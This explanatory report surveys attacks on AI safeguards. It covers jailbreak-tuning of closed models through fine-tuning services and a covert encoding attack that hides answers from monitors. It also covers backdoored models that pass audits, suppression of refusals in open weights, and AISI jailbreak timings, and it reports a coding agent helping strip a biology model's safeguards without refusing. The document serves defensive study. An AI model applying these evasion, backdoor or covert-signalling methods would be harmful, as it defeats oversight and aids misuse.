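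The judge can give poor responses high scores, though. One tuned version of R1 scored above 93%, but the researchers read its output and found that the quality had dropped badly and the reasoning had disappeared. They therefore also read the responses behind their main R1 result and found them typically detailed.

The post's most important remark for closed models is that a simple filter on the models' responses would have protected the three closed models against the attacks. Murphy and colleagues added that developers barely seemed to be trying. They didn't report testing such a filter, and they warned that nobody knows how to guarantee safety against more sophisticated attacks. Their remark is still plausible, because the tuned models gave harmful responses in readable text, and only the closed providers could have imposed such a filter on every user.

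In July the institute followed up with a larger study, *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen et al., 2025), which added GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and several other models. Its attacks scored close to the maximum on the strongest tunable models of all three companies. A job on a closed model cost about $50 on average and took between 1.5 and 4 hours, while the much smaller open models in the study took about 15 minutes on high-end GPUs. The attack on GPT-4.1, then OpenAI's newest tunable model, took ten minutes of engineering and less than an hour in total. In several cases newer models were more vulnerable than older ones.

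The July study also found that fine-tuning was more effective for attackers than prompting, which is all that a text-only service allows. In one set of tests, no prompt-based jailbreak took Gemini 2.0 Flash above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, or any other model above 0.5, while jailbreak-tuning reached 0.8 or more. After jailbreak-tuning, all of the four OpenAI models tested on MMLU except GPT-4.1 mini kept roughly their original scores.

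Google's cloud service, Vertex AI, didn't screen training data at the time, so the team could train Gemini models once on unrestricted harmful data and once on the kind of data that had passed the other providers' screens. Restricting the data weakened the attack, but less on the newer model. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored about 50 percentage points lower with the restricted data, while 2.0 Flash scored only 10 to 20 points lower. A provider would have to adjust its screening for each model it sells and make it stricter as models learn faster from less data.

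These scores mostly measure whether a model is willing to help. StrongREJECT checks whether a response is specific and convincing, but not whether it is correct or complete. The study also left out agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Murphy and colleagues say that once every tuned model is willing to help, what matters is how capable it is, which they couldn't determine. They advise developers to treat every release of a tunable model as also releasing an "evil twin" that is equally capable but doesn't refuse requests, and to test before release whether that twin could cause severe harm.

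### Why checking one item at a time has a limit

OpenAI's screen rejects a fine-tuning dataset if too many of its examples break the usage policies, but it judges each example by itself. Filters on prompts and responses usually work the same way, judging one exchange at a time. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025), at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, call these pointwise defences. Their paper, *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, shows that there are attacks no pointwise defence can stop, however accurate it is.

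Their argument rests on two facts. First, providers allow some requests that contain harmful text because the requests are legitimate, such as when a moderator needs to classify a threat or a translator needs to translate one. Second, a model usually has several equally natural ways to give the same response. Fine-tuning can teach the model to use the choice among them as a code. An outsider sees a sensible response to a permitted request, while the customer, who knows the code, also reads a hidden message.

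Suppose a filter checks each exchange separately and allows every exchange that an honest customer might have. If an attack consists only of such exchanges, the filter allows all of them. The harm lies in the pattern across exchanges, which the filter never checks. A stricter filter could block some of the attack, but only by blocking honest customers too.

Davies and colleagues tested this attack on GPT-4o through OpenAI's service, using multiple-choice questions about explosives and copyright theft. In the more effective of two versions, the tuned model conveyed the right answer to 98.4% of new explosives questions and all of the copyright questions. The researchers then added two monitors of their own, built on OpenAI's o1-mini, one to detect violations of OpenAI's rules and the other to detect anything suspicious. With these monitors in place, the success rates were 96.7% and 100%. The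 other version's rates fell to 82.0% and 87.2%, mostly because a monitor misapplied its instructions and flagged exchanges it should have allowed. Older attacks that hid harmful content in ciphers had success rates of only 16% to 34% against the same monitors.

The result is more a proof of principle than a practical threat, and Davies and colleagues don't think it is the most practical attack available. A choice among k equally likely responses carries log₂ k bits of information, so a choice among four carries two bits, enough for one multiple-choice answer. At that rate, a page of 2,000 letters, at about five bits a letter, would need about 5,000 exchanges. The researchers sketched an extension to free text but didn't test it, and they thought it might reduce answer quality.

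### Defences that look beyond the training file

Filtering the output avoids the weakness of data screening because it can block harmful responses regardless of how the customer trained the model. Such a filter would probably have stopped FAR.AI's attack. It can also catch some disguised responses. The two o1-mini monitors blocked between 66% and 77% of the ciphered exchanges, and a stronger model that Davies and colleagues tried as the monitor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could decode the ciphers outright.

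An output filter that reads one response at a time is also a pointwise defence, and the hidden-code attack gets past it. However, the filter forces the attacker to use a slow channel instead of plain text. Someone who wants working instructions for a complicated task would have to send thousands of small, unusual requests and decode the results.

Account-level monitoring, in which the provider analyses many exchanges together, can pick up that kind of behaviour. For example, the provider can look for long runs of near-identical requests from one customer. The argument about D doesn't apply here, because the provider is now examining the pattern itself. But this defence isn't guaranteed to work. Davies and colleagues point out that training files can be very large and that a customer may bury the relevant exchanges among unrelated ones. They also found that GPT-4o mini could still learn the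 code when each answer had nine possible phrasings, which makes the pattern harder to see. Such monitoring is also expensive and prone to false alarms.

Identity checks don't depend on the training data. A customer who has proved who they are risks more by trying to tamper with a model, and can't easily return under a new name after a ban. Such checks are probably the cheapest way to stop casual attackers, though a patient group with a real company could still pass. The experiments don't show whether the checks work, because they tested only whether a provider would train and serve a compliant model, not whether it would later identify the customer or how long it would leave the model running.

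Audits of the tuned model, such as OpenAI's 13-category test, should work best against accidental damage. A company that has accidentally weakened its model's safeguards by training on an ordinary dataset like Alpaca isn't hiding anything, so plain harmful requests will expose the problem. A deliberate attacker can hide the damage behind a backdoor, a secret trigger that changes the model's behaviour. Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo this way. On test questions without the trigger, its responses got the worst harmfulness rating only 4.2% of the time, not far above the original model's 1.8%. With the trigger, the rate was 63.3%. An audit that asks only plain questions would probably have passed this model.

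Davies and colleagues write that providers can also use training methods that make a model harder to retrain for harm, check the model's internal activity for signs of a harmful exchange, or have the tuned model judge how harmful its own inputs are. They didn't test these defenses against their attack.

No single check is reliable, but a closed provider can run all of them at once, and they fail in different ways. The backdoored model that passes an audit still has to produce harmful text, which an output filter can block. An attacker who avoids readable text has to send far more requests, which makes account monitoring easier. None of the published experiments attacked a service running all the checks, so nobody knows how low f would go.

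### What customers can still tune

Many of the models in these experiments are being retired. OpenAI scheduled fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for shutdown on October 23, 2026. The shutdown also includes GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest of the three models that OpenAI still offered for fine-tuning on example responses in June 2026, and o4-mini, a small reasoning model that customers could fine-tune by another method.

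GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini can still be fine-tuned. Both date from April 2025, and by August 2026 OpenAI was recommending GPT-5.6 models as replacements for much of what it retired. The group of customers who can tune them is also shrinking. According to OpenAI, since July 2 an organisation can start a new job only if it has used a fine-tuned model within the previous 60 days. OpenAI didn't say in its notice whether safety influenced the decision. Either way, a new attacker can't sign up and would need an established customer's cooperation or control of its account.

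OpenAI's withdrawal doesn't end access to fine-tuning, because Microsoft offers it for some of the same models on its own schedule. In February, a Microsoft employee wrote in a company post, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), that current customers could keep training both models. In April, Microsoft made training for o4-mini available from more than 13 regions at lower prices. In its May round-up, *What's new in Microsoft Foundry*, Microsoft moved fine-tuning of GPT-5 to "gated" general availability, meaning the service is a finished product but not open to everyone.

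In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, listed the models that Google and Anthropic let customers fine-tune. Google offered five Gemini models, including 2.5 Pro, which the institute assessed as Google's flagship. Anthropic offered only Claude 3 Haiku, a small and already old model, through Amazon's Bedrock. Either company may have changed its offering since then.

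| Provider | Closed models customers could tune | Who, and as of when |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | Active existing customers, until January 6, 2027 |
| Microsoft | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini | Existing customers, February 2026 |
| Microsoft | o4-mini | Offered in more than 13 regions, April 2026 |
| Microsoft | GPT-5 | Gated access, May 2026 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite; Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite | Customers of Vertex AI, late 2025 |
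| Anthropic, through Amazon | Claude 3 Haiku | Customers of Bedrock, late 2025 |

The institute noted safety mitigations at both Google and Anthropic, but didn't say how well they work. Its entry for Google refers to the company's page on safety settings, which control filters on prompts and responses. This doesn't contradict FAR.AI's finding that Vertex AI didn't screen training data, because the filters operate at a different stage. If customers can't turn it off, such a filter would be more useful against FAR.AI's attack than screening the training data.

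These experiments didn't test reinforcement fine-tuning, which is available for GPT-5 and o4-mini. The customer supplies tasks and a way of grading the model's attempts, and the training reinforces whatever earns high grades. The customer doesn't have to write example responses, so a provider that screens the upload has less text to inspect and would also need to examine the grader. Microsoft has advertised a form of this training in which GPT-5 learns to use the customer's software tools. The risk from that training could be higher or lower than question-and-answer tests suggest.

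How much the older results still matter also depends on what models an attacker could get elsewhere. GPT-4.1 is now about 20 months old and GPT-5 about 16, and Bengio and colleagues estimated that the leading open models lag closed ones by less than a year. An attacker who tampers with either GPT model therefore probably ends up with one no better than they could download, on a service that keeps logs. The main attraction would be convenience. In late 2025, by contrast, Google's customers could tune Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was then near the frontier.

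The claim that users cannot modify the newest closed models therefore rests largely on providers not selling fine-tuning for them, a business decision that providers can reverse. If OpenAI or Anthropic offered fine-tuning of a flagship model with only the checks used in 2025, the FAR.AI results would be the best available guide to what would happen. In those experiments, newer models were no harder to tamper with than older ones.

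## Experiments on tampering with downloaded weights

A provider can stop selling fine-tuning, but once people have downloaded a model, the only protection left against tampering is whatever the developer built into the weights. Researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove, but these attempts have mostly failed under independent testing. Keeping dangerous knowledge out of models in the first place has worked much better, although in the cases with published prices, an attacker with the right data could undo it for less than $100.

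### Two ways to alter a model

Fine-tuning works the same way on a private machine as on a provider's, except that the person who holds the weights makes every choice, including the examples, the method and the number of steps. No provider screens the examples or tests the result. If a run damages the model, the person can start again from the original file.

The other kind of tampering changes the model's internal activity. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers passes a long list of numbers to the next. Researchers found in 2024 that a single pattern in these numbers largely controls whether a model refuses. Someone who runs the model can suppress this pattern, and most refusals disappear. This takes no training, only enough computing power to run the model. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) argue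 for testing models against both kinds of tampering, much as engineers design buildings for loads several times greater than they expect.

Neither kind leaves a trace with the developer, because both happen on machines the developer has no connection to. A site such as Hugging Face may record the download, but the record is the same whether the user wants a private chatbot or a model without safeguards.

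Like Özcan and colleagues, Casper and colleagues put the number of open models that people have altered to disable safeguards in the thousands. These figures leave out private copies and don't show how many people use the models, or for what. A better count would be difficult because, according to Casper and colleagues, tracing which models on Hugging Face descend from which would take millions of pairwise comparisons with current methods. Watermarks, hidden signals meant to identify a model or its output, can become undetectable after ordinary changes such as fine-tuning.

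### What it costs

In 2023, Lermen and colleagues reported removing the safety training of Llama 2 70B, the largest model in Meta's Llama 2 family, for less than $200. Casper and colleagues later wrote that even if a model resists thousands of steps of fine-tuning, the attack "may only take minutes and cost tens of dollars". This was an informed guess, not a measurement, and they did not settle how hard it would be for an attacker to find suitable training data.

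Tampering also takes less skill than it did. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes an experiment with Evo 2, an open model trained on DNA sequences. Its developers had left certain viruses out of the training data as a precaution. A non-expert undid this in a weekend with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which never refused. GovAI thinks the risk from the altered model is most likely low, because other public models already outperform it. But Claude Code was running on a closed model, and its host's safeguards and monitoring didn't prevent it from being used to tamper with an open one.

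The largest open models are harder to handle. Reuters' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, in the class of models with three trillion weights. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b takes up a little over half a byte per weight. At that rate, three trillion weights would take up about 1.7 terabytes and need at least 21 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Few people own that much hardware, but renting three machines with eight GPUs each would cost $96 an hour at $4 per GPU.

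Fine-tuning all the weights would take several times as many GPUs as running the model. Training a small add-on, or changing the model's internal activity, needs little more memory than running it. A company or a well-funded criminal group could therefore afford to tamper with the model, but would need someone who can run a model across many machines.

Size makes a bigger difference to everyone else. Anyone with a good computer can use an altered small model once it is posted, but an altered copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro is useless to a person who can't host it. Most people would have to buy access from someone who can. That seller would need rented hardware and a way to take payment, which gives cloud companies and investigators something to look for. Very large open models may restore a little of the control that a closed host has, although the original developer still can't see how the altered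 copy is used, and the effect will fade as hardware gets cheaper.

### Defences meant to keep refusals in place

Researchers have published dozens of methods meant to make a model's refusals survive tampering. They often report that their methods resist thousands of fine-tuning steps or more. But according to Casper and colleagues, when other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best withstand only several hundred steps.

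*TamperBench*, the benchmark by Hossain and colleagues, tests such claims under common conditions. It covers 21 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with between 0.6 and 8 billion weights. Five are versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had specially trained to resist attack. The benchmark applies nine kinds of tampering:

- fine-tuning on harmless data, with either all the weights or a small add-on
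- fine-tuning on harmful data, again in both forms
- harmful fine-tuning in several languages
- three forms of jailbreak-tuning, the method from FAR.AI's experiments on closed models
- one attack on internal activity

The researchers tried 40 combinations of settings for each pairing of model and attack. They excluded runs in which the model lost more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and kept the most harmful of the remaining results, as measured by StrongREJECT on a scale from 0 to 1. Without this limit, the version of Qwen3-8B rated most harmful scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%.

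Each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 under the attack that worked best against it. One form of jailbreak-tuning was the most effective method, averaging 0.84, but the simplest method, ordinary fine-tuning on harmful data, was nearly as effective, averaging 0.81 to 0.82. In smaller trials, larger models were no harder to tamper with. Llama 3 70B scored 0.93 after fine-tuning on 64 examples, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version.

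Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to three models. TAR, which simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the model so that they work less well, did best by a small margin. It lowered the average score under malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD stayed within 0.04 of the undefended score on two of the models. CTRL and T-Vaccine did the most damage to the model itself, cutting MMLU-Pro scores on the Llama models from 38–46% to 7–9%, roughly what random guessing would give. Even then, harmfulness after an attack was 0.70 or higher. Hossain and colleagues named Triplet as a leading defence in an earlier abstract, but not in the later conference version.

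The TAR and CRL models released by the defences' own developers gave similar results. TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but the model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. CRL barely helped against malicious attacks, but it did help against accidents. After harmless fine-tuning, average harmfulness was 0.26 with CRL and 0.35 without it.

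Some defences did much better against a weaker attack, limited to 64 training steps and data that was only 2% harmful. After the researchers tuned Booster for this attack, it cut harmfulness on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, no tuned defence got the score below 0.82. Someone with downloaded weights can ignore these limits, but a company that sells hosted fine-tuning can cap the number of steps and screen out most of the harmful examples. A defence invented for open models could therefore be more useful to a closed provider.

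An attacker may not need to train the model at all. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested TAR and another defence, SEAM, which tries to make harmful fine-tuning wreck the model's general ability. They suppressed the internal pattern behind refusals in protected versions of Llama 3.1 8B. This involves no fine-tuning, so it doesn't trigger the damage SEAM is designed to cause. On one set of harmful prompts, the share of successful attacks rose from 2% to 73% with SEAM and from 5% to 26% with TAR.

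These rates somewhat overstate the attacker's success, because Kuo and colleagues tried 96 settings and counted a prompt as a success if any of them worked. But ten settings picked in advance still achieved 85% of the full rate on average. The attack on internal activity in *TamperBench* was fairly weak against models of this size, probably because it used a different technique that disturbs the model's representation of the prompt rather than directly targeting refusals. Kuo and colleagues also proposed training the model against this kind of attack, but this reduced success rates by only 10% to 20%.

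*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a study for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, reached the same conclusion with three other models. One had a self-destructive defence like SEAM, and another had gone through safety training from the start of its development. The researchers used one attack that suppressed refusals inside the model and another that combined malicious standing instructions with control over how a response begins. Only the first is tampering, because the second leaves the weights and internal activity unchanged. Both produced substantially more harmful responses. A host could block both by keeping the model's internals out of reach and controlling the standing instructions.

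### Leaving the knowledge out

These defences share a weakness in that they leave the harmful knowledge in the model. Kuo and colleagues note that fine-tuning attacks often just remove refusals from a model that learned the harmful material in its original training. Removing refusals takes little data. If the model never learned the material, an attacker has to teach it, which takes relevant data, more computing power and a way to check whether the new responses are right.

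Tests such as StrongREJECT don't separate the two cases well, because a willing but ignorant model could score highly while getting the facts wrong.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether a developer can prevent a model from learning dangerous knowledge. They trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text from which they had removed documents related to biological threats. Their stand-in for dangerous knowledge was a public set of multiple-choice questions written to be related to biological threats but harmless.

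Their filter had two stages. A program searched each document for words from a blocklist and passed those with fewer than two matches, more than 90% of the total. A small AI classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, then selected which of the rest to remove. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing that went into training a model. In a stricter version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more matches, about 8% of the main training text. This also removed a lot of harmless biology text, but the filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests.

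The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as the best earlier defences. Fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated text didn't bring the knowledge back either. The comparison defence, circuit breaking, is applied after training to scramble the model's processing of harmful material, and it quickly failed under the same harmless fine-tuning.

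Filtering doesn't help if the user supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions and gave the models a scientific abstract containing the answer to each, and the filtered models did well. Circuit breaking reduced their ability to use the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

It is unclear how much this weakness matters. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right document could often read it without a model's help. Casper and colleagues, several of whom also worked on *Deep Ignorance*, add that human experts search for technical information better than novices do. They suggest that a model that knows a field may likewise search it better than one that doesn't. If so, filtering would still help when the model has access to the web. To their knowledge, nobody had tested this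 in large models.

Fine-tuning for 10,000 steps also costs little. O'Brien and colleagues' four fine-tuning runs took about 17 hours on two high-end GPUs. From this, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that a single run costs about $50 and that reversing the safeguard costs less than $100. The estimate assumes that the attacker already has a suitable dataset and knows how to use it. On that estimate, Casper and colleagues' "tens of dollars" was about right, though "minutes" was too short for this case.

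### The same test on protein models

Maiwald and colleagues, many of them from the UK AI Security Institute, asked whether the effects of filtering last longer in specialised biological models. Protein language models learn from amino acid sequences instead of text, and biologists use them for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will change a protein. Developers usually release the weights, and some already leave viral data out of training.

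The researchers trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion weights, both with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering out viral proteins made the models worse at predicting them and left performance on other proteins almost unchanged. Unfiltered models got better at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins as they got larger. Filtered models improved only 36% as much on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins.

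Fine-tuning on the missing sequences then restored nearly all of the lost ability. The table shows how much computation it takes to recover basic prediction of viral sequences. One exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, and the prices are based on $4 an hour for a high-end GPU.

| Weights in the model | Computing needed to recover | Approximate price |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 exaFLOPs | $1–1.50 |
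| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 exaFLOPs | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 exaFLOPs | $47–79 |

The UK AI Security Institute called the filtering effective and selective, "but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* also concluded from tests on biological models that filtering alone is not enough.

The trend in the table is more encouraging for defenders than the prices are. From the first row to the last, the model grows 20-fold but the computing needed grows at least 32-fold, because filtering leaves a bigger gap in a larger model. If the price rose only in proportion to size from there, recovery in a model with three trillion weights would cost roughly $47,000 to $79,000, which would deter a hobbyist but not a well-funded group. This is a very long extrapolation, from protein models to language models and from one training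 run per size. Many of the largest language models also use only part of their weights for each token, which would lower the price.

Maiwald and colleagues also warn that cheaper attacks may exist, since they tried only one kind of fine-tuning. Their tests measure how well a model predicts viral proteins, not whether anyone could use it to do harm.

### What OpenAI and Moonshot did before release

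OpenAI tampered with gpt-oss to decide whether it was safe to publish. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) acted as a well-resourced attacker and fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they gave it a web browser and trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats. For hacking, they trained it to use programming tools to solve security contests, in which players break into practice systems.

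Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the company's threshold for high risk in both fields. The altered gpt-oss may have slightly increased what open models could do in biology, but it didn't advance the frontier by much. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss.

This test is much better than asking whether the original model refuses, because it measures ability after tampering, which *TamperBench* mostly leaves out. But the result doesn't show that gpt-oss resists tampering. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology text from the training data, and according to Casper and colleagues, Wallace and colleagues found this filtering ineffective. OpenAI considered the model safe enough to release because it wasn't very dangerous even at its worst. That argument weakens as models become more capable, and it depends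 on OpenAI's team having found roughly what later attackers will find with better methods.

Few developers have published anything comparable. Casper and colleagues looked at the documentation of ten widely downloaded open model families released in 2025. For six families, the developers mentioned curating training data for safety. None mentioned training for tamper resistance, and only gpt-oss's developer reported tests of what tampering could do. Others may have run such tests without reporting them.

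Moonshot tried to remove an ability before publishing. The company took material related to cyberattacks out of the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, saying that it didn't want to push the limits of what freely available models can do. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports scores from Moonshot's in-house test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws:

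| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, version trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, released version | 81% |
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |

The filtering doubled the share of tasks that Kimi failed, from 9.5% to 19%. It also lowered Kimi's score below that of DeepSeek's rival open model, so on this test an attacker would gain nothing by choosing Kimi. However, the released model still scored far higher than Moonshot's previous model, because the filtering removed only about a sixth of the improvement.

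This is probably partly because hacking draws on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. On a test of coding agents, the released model scored 65.7%, within a point of Claude Opus 5.5. Casper and colleagues had already listed hacking as a case where filtering might work poorly, because attackers and defenders use much of the same knowledge. Filtering seems to work best when a developer can remove a whole branch of science.

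Moonshot's scores compare the two versions as the company trained them, so they don't measure how much of the missing 9.5 points someone could restore by fine-tuning the released model on public security material. Refusals are unlikely to make up the difference. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the safeguards of the earlier Kimi K3 didn't stop it from attempting exploits and attacks in official tests, so an attacker wouldn't have needed to tamper with that model.

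### Are open models becoming more like closed ones?

If an open model lacked a dangerous ability and nobody could restore it with little effort, withholding its weights would do little to prevent that kind of misuse. No release described here meets both conditions. *Deep Ignorance* comes closest, but its models are small and its tests cover only factual knowledge.

Filtering training data has narrowed the difference between open and closed models most for accidental tampering. A business that fine-tunes a model on its own documents could easily weaken the model's refusals by mistake, but is unlikely to restore knowledge that was filtered out.

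The gain is smaller against deliberate attackers, partly because closed developers can filter too. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports an Anthropic experiment in which filtering cut a model's accuracy on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons by 33%, relative to a baseline of random guessing. A fair comparison is therefore between a filtered open model and a filtered closed one, and the host of the closed model can still watch for people supplying the missing information in their prompts. O'Brien and colleagues see filtered models' ability to use supplied information as useful for a closed provider, which could give a model access to a database of sensitive knowledge only when it works for trusted users.

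A developer that releases its weights might get some of the same control by restricting data. In Maiwald and colleagues' experiments, filtering mostly affected the virus families the researchers removed, and the models didn't generalize to those families from the others. An attacker therefore needs the missing data itself. Most of that data is already public for proteins, which is why recovery took so few resources. Where the data isn't public yet, keeping it restricted could make filtering effective for much longer, even in a model anyone can download.

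## Timed attacks and the months that withholding buys

Researchers have measured attacks on models in dollars, training steps and harmfulness scores, which makes it hard to compare closed models with open ones. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has come closest to a common measure by timing how long its experts need to defeat a model's safeguards. It has also estimated how many months open models trail closed ones in ability. That lag limits how long withholding weights can help, because attackers no longer need a closed model once someone has released an equally capable open one.

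### Hours to a universal jailbreak

AISI's experts look for a universal jailbreak, a single attack that works on a wide range of malicious requests to one model. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Xander Davies, whose team does this testing, compared it to a recipe. A harmful project takes many exchanges with a model, so a strong attack has to keep extracting information nearly as accurate as a similar model would give without safeguards. AISI measures how long an expert takes to find such an attack.

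AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading models that came out six months apart. An expert got past the older model's protections against biological misuse in 10 minutes, with an attack that was already public. The newer model took over 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and the team had to develop a new attack. Davies gave two further comparisons:

| Comparison | Weaker protection | Stronger protection |
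|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| One model, different kinds of request | About 10 minutes for other harms | About 5 hours for biological misuse |
| Recent models from different providers | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, so even the best safeguards only slow attacks. The delay depends mostly on the company's effort. In a public competition AISI held with the security company Gray Swan AI, differences in general ability explained less than 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack (R² = 0.097).

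AISI describes attacks on open-weight models as much faster than attacks on well-defended closed models, but about as fast as attacks on closed models with weaker protection. Keeping weights closed therefore makes strong safeguards possible but doesn't guarantee them. An expert needed about 10 minutes to get help with a non-biological crime from the model in Davies's second comparison, and keeping its weights secret made little difference. FAR.AI's fine-tuning attack on GPT-4.1 was almost as quick.

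In a more recent test of safeguards against hacking, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a closed model from April 2026, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI had supplied for the test, including tasks that take the model many steps. Six hours is close to the longest times for biological misuse in 2025, which suggests that at least one company has extended its heavier protections to hacking. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not check whether the final version worked because of a configuration problem.

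### What the clock leaves out

Davies called expert time a "pretty rough metric". It depends on who is attacking, and AISI's team had two years of practice and a stock of earlier attacks. AISI expects a novice would take far longer. The team also keeps improving, so a defence that took it 7 hours to break in late 2025 is probably stronger than one that took it 7 hours a year earlier. Each comparison also rests on very few models, which AISI doesn't name.

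Automation makes counts of expert hours harder to interpret. In February 2026, AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. When software does the searching, an attacker may mainly need computing power and access to the model, which those counts don't measure.

AISI's timings also stop when the expert finds an attack, but an attacker has to keep it working. Suppose a new universal jailbreak takes 7 hours to find and the host discovers and blocks each one after two weeks. A year of access then takes 26 × 7 = 182 expert hours. If the host needs six months to notice, it takes only 14 hours. An attack on an open model might take 10 minutes and works for as long as someone keeps the file. In this example, the host gains far more by responding quickly than by doubling the time the first break-in takes.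 AISI's timings don't measure how quickly the host responds or how likely it is to ban the attacker.

### How far open models trail in hacking

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two recent open models, GLM-5.2 from Z.AI and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed ones. It put the open models 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

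The comparison used a set of 70 short tasks and a simulated attack on a company network. The tasks cover areas such as finding software flaws, reverse engineering and cryptography, and range from ones that suit a technical person with no security training to ones that normally require more than ten years' experience. The simulated attack, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps and involves about 20 computers. It starts after the attacker has gained initial access and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

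| Open model | Closest closed model on the 70 short tasks | Progress in the 32-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, about 4 months older | As far as Claude Opus 4.5, just under 7 months older |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

The headline range slightly understates the lag for DeepSeek, which did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and wasn't the best at hacking in its time. Clark (2026), in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 465*, placed DeepSeek somewhere between Opus 4.5 and the older GPT-5 on the short tasks, which would make its lag five to eight months. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations and can't always tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or long-range planning. But AISI made no special effort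 to get the best performance out of the open models, so it may have slightly underrated them.

Refusals barely got in the way. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally declined a task, mostly in reverse engineering, but this hardly slowed the testing.

The open models were also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. One Opus attempt cost as much as 71 DeepSeek attempts, though repeated attempts don't help if they all stall at the same step. On short tasks that both models being compared solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task against $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek cost $0.28 against $12.50 for Opus 4.5. AISI ran the open models through other hosts, so its costs may have differed.

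Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out the same month. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Four closed models had already done so, the best two in six and seven of ten attempts.

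In a separate test, the models tried to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. The most serious attacks let the attacker run any code on the target. The leading models built such attacks for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 built none of this kind.

UK AISI and CAISI switched off the US models' system-level safeguards for these tests, so the results compare ability alone. Ordinary users of those models face the safeguards, whereas Kimi K3's own safeguards did not limit its performance. The gap between what an anonymous attacker could get from the US models and from Kimi K3 was therefore probably smaller than the gap in scores.

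### The lag in general ability

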